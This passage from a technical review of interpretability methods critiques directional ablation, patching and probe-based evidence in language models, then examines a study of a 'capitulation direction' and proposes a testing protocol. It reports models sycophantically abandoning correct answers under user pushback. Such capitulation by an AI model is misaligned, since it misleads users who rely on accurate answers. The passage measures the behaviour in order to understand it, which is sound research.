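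That figure depends on leaving the connected part at its shortened length. If we scale it to length one, as a proper projection requires, it keeps all of the effect and the output is 5. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the problem worse, but in this example rescaling removes the problem. With or without scaling, the test still fails to single out the misleading direction, whose connected part keeps all of its effect when scaled and 40 per cent when not. The test fails because a network with one output has only one connected direction, and every candidate's connected part points along it. GPT-2's feed-forward network has 768 outputs, so the test is more informative there.

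In their reply, Wu and colleagues also criticise the experiments. They consider flipping 4.2 per cent of answers a failure to find anything, and point out that a patch can halve a lead without changing the answer, for instance by lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues respond to this kind of objection in their paper, arguing that several components in GPT-2 contribute to the answer and that three with an effect of this size would together change it. On factual recall, Wu and colleagues object that each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts. This is a strong objection to treating those directions as general features, but it doesn't explain why the effect disappears without the disconnected part.

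The deeper disagreement is about how to divide up a computation. The three-unit network's output can be written as

$$x + x - x,$$

where the first term comes from the third unit and the other two come from the directions $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. On this account, ablating the first of those directions removes a real contribution that the second one normally cancels. Nothing in the algebra rules this out. Makelov and colleagues concede that a rotation of the hidden units makes the misleading direction look like the right one.

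Their case against cancellation in GPT-2 is empirical. They argue that such a direction should exist in every feed-forward layer between two components that communicate through the residual stream, and strong signals seem unlikely to cancel almost exactly that often. The result with random weights also counts against a learned mechanism. These are good reasons, but they assume that attention heads and feed-forward layers are the right units of explanation.

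Much of the dispute is now about wording. Wu and colleagues reproduced the contrast in GPT-2, flipping 70 per cent of answers in the residual stream and 4 per cent in the feed-forward layer. Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote their reply, also co-wrote the published version of the original paper (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024), which adds that the effect seems strongest when a direction overfits a small dataset. The feed-forward direction is a discovery about what an intervention can make a model do, but its effect is misleading as evidence of what the intact model uses, because patching the whole layer shows no such contribution.

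### How safe is the residual stream?

Makelov and colleagues recommend looking for directions in the residual stream because everything that earlier components write at a position passes through it. A signal can skip a feed-forward layer, leaving a direction there dormant, but it can't skip the residual stream at its own position. They conclude that their residual-stream directions can't be both causal and dormant.

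A misleading direction can work even in a complete bottleneck, as it does in the three hidden units. The residual stream makes disconnected directions harder to find. After layer 8 of GPT-2, Makelov and colleagues found no direction that is disconnected from all later components. But a direction may still be disconnected from the components that matter for one task.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) provides the best evidence on how often this happens. It compares patching along one trained direction with patching the whole residual-stream activation at the same place. To first order, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of the activation add up to the effect of patching the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect.

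For instance, suppose two prompts' activations differ by $(1, 0)$ at some layer, and the output depends only on the second coordinate. Patching the whole activation doesn't change the output. Patching along $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ moves the activation by $(0.5, 0.5)$ and changes the output by 0.5, while patching along the perpendicular direction changes it by −0.5.

At the last activation before the output, patching the whole activation has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole prompt. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested 14 models at this point. In 1,124 combinations of model and task, patching some direction could have a larger effect than patching the whole activation, and DAS with its usual training loss found such a direction in 1,096 of them. The median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times that of the whole activation, depending on the model. When they changed only the loss, so that training aimed to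 match the effect of replacing the prompt, the median direction came within 3.0 per cent of that effect. Most of the excess therefore comes from rewarding the largest possible effect.

They compared patching the trained direction with patching the whole activation earlier in the network, at 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region in six small models. The trained direction had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them. At 4,300, it changed the output although patching the whole activation did not detectably shift the output the same way, even when another region of the sentence was patched too. The median size of these effects was 4 per cent of the effect of replacing the prompt, but a tenth of them exceeded 43 per cent.

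Much of the excess comes from changes in attention. Patching a direction can make the last token attend more to the patched position, even where patching the whole activation would leave attention unchanged. Holding attention fixed removed 58 per cent of the summed excess, but whole-activation patches kept 90 per cent of their summed effect.

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested patching rather than ablation, but projection ablation is the same operation with the incoming component set to zero, so the first-order argument still applies. Ablating a direction in the residual stream is probably less likely to mislead than ablating one in a feed-forward layer. In either place, a direction trained for its effect needs checking to see whether the model normally uses it.

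Inspecting the edited activation is not enough to tell whether an ablation is misleading. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reports that distance from normal activations failed to identify misleading interventions in models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Tracing the effect into later layers identified them when individual units revealed the hidden pathway. When the pathway ran through combinations of units that each stayed within their normal range, moving the activation back towards natural ones detected only some cases. In the derivation above, one could test this directly by ablating $v$ and then resetting the component along $m$ to its intact value. The behaviour would return, although $v$'s original signal would still be incomplete.

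### Changing the probe's reading but not the answer

A direction like $d$ can also mislead without a dormant partner, because a probe can read a direction that the model doesn't use. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, looked for such directions in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They told the model to answer factual questions falsely with "True" or "False", and used a probe at layer 20 that separates true statements from false ones.

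Tiwari and colleagues ranked the 16,384 entries of an SAE by how closely each decoder vector aligns with the probe, and separately by how strongly a small change in the entry affects the model's lead for "True" over "False". The two rankings shared only 12 of their top 100 entries. They then subtracted the contributions of entries that ranked high on both lists, of entries that ranked high only for the probe, and of random entries.

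Ablating 16 shared entries flipped 13 per cent of answers, and ablating 54 flipped 27 per cent. Ablating probe-only entries flipped 6 per cent, and ablating random entries flipped 1 per cent. However, ablating probe-only entries changed the probe's reading more than ablating shared ones, with relative shifts of 0.24 and 0.05 respectively. Every output was still a valid "True" or "False".

Two dot products explain how this is possible. If $w$ is the probe's weight vector and $g$ is the gradient of the model's lead, subtracting an entry's contribution $z_i d_i$ changes them by roughly

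$$\Delta_{\text{probe}} = -z_i\,(w \cdot d_i) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Delta_{\text{lead}} \approx -z_i\,(g \cdot d_i).$$

If an entry has $z_i = 1$, $w \cdot d_i = 0.8$ and $g \cdot d_i = 0$, ablating it lowers the probe's reading by 0.8 and leaves the answer unchanged. If instead $w \cdot d_i = 0.2$ and $g \cdot d_i = 0.6$, ablating it lowers the reading by only 0.2 but may change the answer. A large fall in a probe's score after ablation is therefore not evidence that the model used what the probe measures.

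The amount of activation removed doesn't explain why ablating shared entries flipped more answers. Ablating the 16 entries best aligned with the probe removed 13.9 per cent of the activation's length and flipped 6 per cent of answers, while ablating 16 shared entries removed 5.7 per cent and flipped twice as many. However, the gap narrowed when Tiwari and colleagues ranked entries on half the data and tested them on the other half: shared entries flipped 12.2 per cent and probe-only entries 8.5. The headline figure of 27 per cent also depends on how many shared entries are ablated. The rate reached 31 per cent with 96 entries but fell to 10 with all 126, because the later entries push the answer the other way. Ablating only some entries can therefore overstate the whole group's contribution.

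Some of the ablation's effect could be a general push towards "False" instead of a loss of information about truth. Of 90 flips among 800 statements, 86 went from "True" to "False", which Tiwari and colleagues take as a sign that the entries are causal. The intact model had answered "True" 710 times, so there were far more of those answers to flip, but they also flipped at a higher rate: 12.1 per cent, compared with 4.4 per cent of "False" answers.

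The probe as a whole did matter to behaviour, since projecting out its full direction flipped 18.1 per cent of answers. Selecting only 16 entries by a combination of alignment and activity flipped 17.6 per cent. Ranking entries by alignment alone was the weak method. All of these results come from one model, one layer and one SAE.

### Moving a computation to another prompt

An ablation may mislead about what a component contributes, even when that component matters to the intact model. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) tested whether attention heads that seem to carry a computation can transfer it to a different prompt, using three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and simple tasks with numbers, dates and times.

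Its clearest example is time arithmetic in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Ablating five selected heads lowered the right answer's log probability by 1.875 nats, compared with at most 0.486 on any other kind of task. Classifiers could read task information from the heads' activations. For the leading head, which is in the first layer, restoring its normal activation across the prompt repaired 82 per cent of the damage, while restoring it where the model generates the answer repaired only 6 per cent. The head therefore passed tests of necessity, readability and repair, but these results don't establish that it specifies which operation the model should perform.

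Quirke then copied the head's activation from a prompt that asks the model to add times into one that asks it to subtract them. If the head carried "add", the answer to the addition should become more likely. It did, by 1.209 nats, which multiplies its probability by about 3.4. But copying from a prompt with the *same* operation as the receiving prompt raised the source's answer by 1.338 nats, or a factor of 3.8. The difference is

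$$1.209 - 1.338 = -0.129,$$

so changing the operation added nothing to the effect. Other candidate answers in the same format rose too. The head apparently carries broad information about the prompt, which the model needs for time arithmetic without its being an instruction to add.

The study tested eight heads or sets of heads in this way. Each repaired at least 70 per cent of the damage at prompt positions, but none cleanly transferred a computation. In Llama-3-8B, one head's activation repaired all of the damage on questions about digits but raised the source prompt's answer by only 0.001 nats in another prompt.

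The failures don't rule out a role for these heads in choosing the operation, because the receiving prompt still contains the word "subtract", which other components can read. In Quirke's check of the method, for example, a direction known to carry a task raised Qwen's success on comparisons from 27 to 80 per cent when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt contained an explicit instruction to do the opposite. In a small model trained for the purpose, a similar direction did override the prompt, but in only one of three training runs.

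Only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task received the full transfer test, each task had only 25 prompts, and the head results have no confidence intervals. The gap of 0.129 is therefore no evidence that the control truly has the larger effect.

A successful transfer also wouldn't show what the model normally uses. In the three-unit network, patching along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ carries the value $x'$ to a new input perfectly, even though it does so through a unit that is zero on every normal input.

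## What does a full test of one candidate direction look like?

After answering a factual question correctly, a language model sometimes switches to a wrong answer when the user objects. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale*, called this capitulation and tested whether it depends on a direction in the residual stream. They fitted a direction, checked that it predicts capitulation on new questions, and then ablated it, but they left out several controls that such a claim needs.

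The study used 568 trivia questions and eight instruction-tuned models: five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion. After a correct answer, the user objected by expressing plain doubt, citing an authority, showing distress or saying that other people disagreed. Each kind of objection came in five wordings. A separate language model graded each reply as a hold (the tested model keeps its correct answer), a flip (it commits to a wrong one) or an abandonment (it commits to none). Aamir and Bin Adil preregistered the study by publishing their hypotheses, thresholds and order of work before collecting data.

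### Fitting the direction within each question

Models flip more often on hard questions, so a simple difference between flips and holds would partly separate hard questions from easy ones. To avoid this, Aamir and Bin Adil compared conversations about the same question. Suppose a model gives in to plain doubt but resists the other three objections. That question contributes the activation before the flip minus the average of the three activations before the holds, all taken at the last token before the model replies. The candidate direction is the average over all $Q$ questions that produced both outcomes:

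$$v \propto \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\left(\bar{h}_q^{\,\text{flip}} - \bar{h}_q^{\,\text{hold}}\right).$$

Anything that the question adds equally to all four activations cancels out.

They scored each direction by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen flip has a larger component along the direction than a randomly chosen hold. Guessing gives 0.5. They used leave-one-question-out scoring, which fits the direction without one question, scores that question's conversations, and repeats this for every question. In a pilot for their earlier study, *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026), a direction scored 0.81 on the 52 conversations they had fitted it to but only 0.53 on questions left out of the fit. The activations had about 30 times as many dimensions as there were conversations, so some direction could separate the conversations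 under almost any labelling. Leaving out single conversations would not have solved the problem, because conversations about the same question share most of their text.

Aamir and Bin Adil built a shuffled-label null by shuffling the flip and hold labels within each question 20 times, refitting and rescoring the direction each time. To pass, a direction had to score at least 0.70 and more than two standard deviations above the average shuffled score. As a positive control, they used the same procedure to find a direction that separates conversations with an objection from those without one. That direction scored 1.000 in all eight models, so the procedure can find a direction, though an objection is much easier to detect than a coming capitulation.

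| Model | Questions with both outcomes | AUROC | Threshold from shuffled labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-0.5B | 17 | 0.678 | 0.686 | fail |
| Qwen-1.5B | 61 | 0.632 | 0.580 | fail |
| Qwen-3B | 66 | 0.617 | 0.572 | fail |
| Qwen-7B | 75 | 0.778 | 0.574 | pass |
| Qwen-14B | 61 | 0.720 | 0.618 | pass |
| Llama-1B | 84 | 0.569 | 0.559 | fail |
| Llama-3B | 84 | 0.655 | 0.603 | fail |
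| Llama-8B | 84 | 0.710 | 0.602 | pass |

Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that a usable direction appears somewhere between 3 and 8 billion parameters, but the scores jump clearly only in Qwen. The Llama scores rise gradually, and they aren't independent, because Meta made the two smaller models by pruning the 8B one. Each score also comes from the model's best layer, which makes it slightly too high. In *Room to Reconsider*, a study of the same behaviour, Lee (2026) found that choosing the best layer inflated a probe's score by about 0.02. Qwen-14B passed the 0.70 threshold by about 0.02 and Llama-8B by about 0.01, so only Qwen-7B passed comfortably.

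The comparison within questions also mixes capitulation with the wording of the objection. Each question has only one conversation for each kind of objection, so a flip and a hold on the same question always follow different objections. In Qwen-7B, 49 questions produced a flip after plain doubt but not after distress, and only 15 did the reverse, so the direction could partly encode the objection's wording. Shuffling the labels can't rule this out, because it breaks their link with wording as well as with capitulation. A direction for wording could therefore still outperform the null.

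There were signs of this in Qwen-7B, where 57 per cent of first-layer attention heads scored above their own shuffled threshold. A first-layer head can hardly carry information about whether the model is about to give in. As a check, Aamir and Bin Adil fitted a separate direction for each kind of objection. Within each model, all pairs of these directions had positive cosines, ranging from 0.10 to 0.50 in Qwen-7B. They take this as a sign that the main direction isn't chiefly a detector of wording. But positive cosines need a baseline too. Lee found a cosine of 0.785 between two fitted directions, but withdrew the measurement because shuffled labels gave values of 0.6 to 0.9.

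### What changed after ablation

Aamir and Bin Adil projected each direction out at every layer and tested the model on questions they had not used in the fitting. They compared flip rates only on questions where the model's first answer was correct both with and without the ablation.

| Model | AUROC | Questions | Flip rate before | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.632 (fail) | 97 | 24.0% | −2.1 [−5.9, +2.1] |
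| Llama-8B | 0.710 (marginal pass) | 177 | 21.2% | +1.4 [−2.0, +4.8] |
| Qwen-7B | 0.778 (pass) | 150 | 17.8% | −4.8 [−8.3, −1.2] |

In 600 conversations with Qwen-7B, the ablation prevented about 29 flips, or 27 per cent of the flips that occurred without it. Abandonments fell from 2.0 to 1.5 per cent, so the model was keeping its correct answers rather than withdrawing them.

Aamir and Bin Adil infer that the further a direction clears the threshold, the more likely it is to affect behaviour. The three estimates don't fit this pattern, since the direction that failed reduced flips by 2.1 points and the one that passed narrowly increased them by 1.4. Qwen-7B is the only model whose interval excludes zero, but this alone doesn't show that its effect differs from the effects in the other two.

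Greenland and colleagues explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (2016) that if the 95 per cent interval for one estimate contains the other estimate, the difference is not significant at the 5 per cent level. The interval for Qwen-1.5B contains the Qwen-7B estimate of −4.8, so the data don't establish that ablation works better in Qwen-7B. The difference is −2.7 points, with an interval of roughly −8 to +3 if the two results are treated as independent.

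Two effects can still differ when their intervals overlap. The intervals for Qwen-7B and Llama-8B overlap between −2.0 and −1.2, but neither contains the other model's estimate. The difference between the estimates is −6.2 points, with an interval of roughly −11 to −1. The effect therefore seems to differ between these two models, but they come from different families, so readability may not be the reason.

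### Measurement hazards

Aamir and Bin Adil reran one model in two 16-bit number formats, changing only the numerical precision, and the grades matched those from 32-bit arithmetic in 88.4 and 89.6 per cent of conversations. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* how rounding can have this effect. If a model always picks the highest-scoring token and the top two are almost tied, a rounding error determines which one it picks, and the rest of the text follows from that choice. Across six models, 49 to 100 per cent of outputs differed between the two 16-bit formats. In Qwen2.5-3B, 19 per cent of answers to maths problems changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

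At that rate, changing the precision could relabel about 60 of Qwen-7B's 600 conversations, twice the net effect of the ablation. Many of those changes would probably cancel out, and the study avoided the problem by using 32-bit arithmetic throughout. Near-ties also mean almost any ablation will change some answers, which is another reason to test control directions.

The program that performed the ablations made Llama-8B repeat itself in 13.3 per cent of replies, compared with under 1 per cent in the program that Aamir and Bin Adil used for ordinary text generation. The rate was the same with and without ablation, so it doesn't bias the comparison, but the null result comes from a model that was not behaving normally.

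Deciding what counts as giving in raises two other problems. In Qwen-1.5B, plain doubt caused more flips than distress, with an odds ratio of 0.41 for distress relative to doubt. If abandonments also count, the ratio becomes 1.47, which reverses the direction but isn't statistically significant. Some wordings also made models respond to the framing of the objection instead of the question. For example, a model might reply that it has no friends when told that its friends disagreed. Such replies made up 50 to 99 per cent of apparent abandonments, depending on the model.

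The fifth hazard affects searches over attention heads. Qwen-7B's best head scored 0.840, above the 0.821 threshold that corrects for testing 784 heads. It still failed because the preregistered rule also required each head to beat its own average shuffled score by two standard deviations, which for this head meant 0.924. Shuffled scores for single heads are extreme more often than in a normal distribution, so this rule rejected a head that had passed the stricter kind of test. Attention heads are worth testing because *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) reports that steering some of them in Gemma-3 reduced switches to wrong answers with little effect on accuracy. Aamir and Bin Adil found readable heads mostly in models whose residual stream was also readable.

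Grading adds further uncertainty. In their earlier study, searching replies for the correct answer missed 18 to 24 percentage points of capitulation, because a reply such as "You're right, it's not Mars" contains the word "Mars". The language model that replaced this search gave the same grade as a human on 81 per cent of 200 replies, all from Qwen-1.5B and Llama-1B.

### What the study leaves open

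The result in Qwen-7B is moderate evidence of sensitivity, but the study ablated no control directions in that model. Aamir and Bin Adil's negative control, Qwen-1.5B, is a different model, so ablating its direction can't show what removing an equal amount of activation would do in Qwen-7B. The 20 directions from shuffled labels were already available and would have been better controls. Ablating the direction that detects an objection would also test whether the model gives in less simply because it detects the objection less.

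Selectivity is the largest gap. An objection can also lead a model to correct a wrong answer, and an ablation that makes the model less likely to change any answer would reduce both flips and corrections. Lee found this effect with steering in Qwen3-4B when the model had to answer without reasoning first. Adding a direction for keeping the answer reduced flips from 6.1 per cent to zero, but it also cut corrections from 13.8 to 1.5 per cent, and accuracy didn't improve. When Lee allowed replies of up to 1,024 tokens, a probe trained on corrections no longer helped to predict flips, so flips and corrections may be separable when the model can reason first. Aamir and Bin Adil limited replies to 150 tokens.

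They measured corrections only in intact models, where Qwen-7B corrected 19.4 per cent of its wrong answers. If $a$ is the share of first answers that are right, the ablation changes final accuracy by

$$a \times (\text{fall in flip rate}) - (1-a) \times (\text{fall in correction rate}).$$

Qwen-7B got about two thirds of the questions right, so lowering its flip rate by 4.8 points would raise final accuracy by 3.2 points. Lowering its correction rate by 9.6 points, or about half, would cancel the gain.

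The ablation might also make the model less willing to agree with users who are right. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, tested this by giving Llama-3-8B-Instruct both sides of each topic, such as "the Earth is flat" and "the Earth is round". Steering against agreement reduced it by 89 per cent on topics where the model had endorsed both sides, and by 14 per cent on established facts. Agreement had started above 90 per cent in both cases. The direction therefore affected sycophantic agreement more than factual agreement, but it was not specific to sycophancy.

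Comparing only questions answered correctly in both conditions can hide a different side effect. If ablation stops the model from answering a question correctly, that question drops out of the comparison. Reporting first-answer accuracy with and without ablation would reveal this.

On stability, the study does well to use new questions and several wordings. The wordings mattered because an earlier finding, that distress caused more flips than plain doubt in Llama-1B, disappeared with five wordings per objection. But the ablation has worked in only one of three models and on one kind of task. Aamir and Bin Adil postponed the ablation of Qwen-14B that their preregistration required, because of a spending limit they had also set in advance.

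The ablation test is fair because the study chose the layer by readability and ablated on new questions, but removing the direction at all layers can't show where the model uses it. The study also tested only one replacement value, zero, which may lie outside the range between the component's typical values before flips and before holds. A more informative test would set the component to its average before a hold, and then to its average before a flip. If the direction carries capitulation, the first change should reduce flips and the second should increase them.

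*Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) reports several of these missing tests for a different behaviour. Answering "yes" or "no" to one question about chess, for example, changes how a model answers another. Armstrong fitted a direction for this effect in 22 models, chose the layers on half of the subjects, tested on the other half, and repeated this with three separate sets of subjects. In the 19 instruction-tuned models, ablating the direction left at most 15 per cent of the effect, while ablating a random direction left 75 to 106 per cent. The random directions were weak controls because they usually held less of the activation than the fitted direction did.

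In the off-target tests, the ablation multiplied Gemma-2-27B's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, by 15.4. Leaving the first token unablated reduced the increase to 10 per cent without restoring the effect of the earlier answer. But in two Qwen3 models, even this narrower ablation reversed 34 and 40 per cent of answers to questions asked on their own. Armstrong concludes that the direction also carries part of a general tendency to answer yes or no, so it isn't specific to consistency with earlier answers.

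### An ordered protocol

1. Before collecting data, write down the claim, the thresholds and the conclusion that each possible result would support. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) describes archiving all of these in advance, including what to conclude if a test fails. *Position* (2026), a proposal for interpretability research, also asks researchers to list the assumptions behind any causal claim.

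2. Build the prompts and off-target measures together. For capitulation, include wrong first answers, users who are right, and unrelated tasks. Also replay each conversation with the objection deleted, as Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, do, because models sometimes change their answers when merely asked again.

3. Check the measurements. Have people grade a sample from every model and condition without knowing which condition it came from. Use the same software and numerical precision throughout.

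4. Divide whole questions into three sets, for fitting the direction, choosing settings and running the final test. Make the last set large enough. Qwen-7B's effect had a standard error of about 1.8 points with 150 questions, so halving the error would take about 600.

5. Fit the direction and test whether it predicts the behaviour on new questions. Put shuffled labels through the same search over layers, and confirm that the procedure can find a known direction. Balance the wording between the two groups.

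6. Prepare several hundred control directions, including some from shuffled labels and some for related properties. Match the size of the disturbance, and report how much each control overlaps with the candidate.

7. Ablate the candidate and the controls on the final test set, using a balanced mean as the replacement value. Train a new probe on the ablated activations to see how much of the property remains.

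8. Score every off-target measure in the same runs. Compare the candidate with the controls on each one, and report the worst loss as well as the average.

9. Ablate the chosen layers alone, then all the other layers together. At the chosen layers, replace the component with values from matched prompts to see whether the behaviour changes in the predicted direction.

10. Refit the direction on different data and repeat the whole procedure with new wordings and models. Report the cosines between refits. For comparison, the directions that Jalal-Kamali fitted to two halves of the data had a cosine of 0.82. Repeat any random pairing of prompts as well. In one of Mazaheri's patching experiments, each of four pairings gave 15 to 23 significant components, but only 14 were significant in all four.

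If the ablation changes nothing, the next step is to look for remaining information, copies and compensation before rejecting the direction.

### Which results support which claim

The hypothetical results below are losses in percentage points after ablating a direction for capitulation. Assume every estimate is precise and repeats on new data, and that a zero rules out any loss large enough to matter. A dash means the researcher did not run the test.

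| Claim | Fewer flips | Same, best control | Fewer corrections | Worst loss on 20 other tasks | Fewer flips, layers 15–20 only | Fewer flips, all other layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An effect | 5 | 1 | 5 | – | – | – |
| A selective effect | 5 | 1 | 0 | – | – | – |
| A localised feature | 5 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| A dedicated feature | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The second row supports selectivity only relative to corrections. In the third row, the direction matters for capitulation in a known range of layers, but another task also depends on it. The last two rows also require the replacement test in step 9 to show that the direction carries capitulation. For Qwen-7B, the first column would read 4.8 and the rest would be dashes, so its result doesn't yet meet the standard for the first row.
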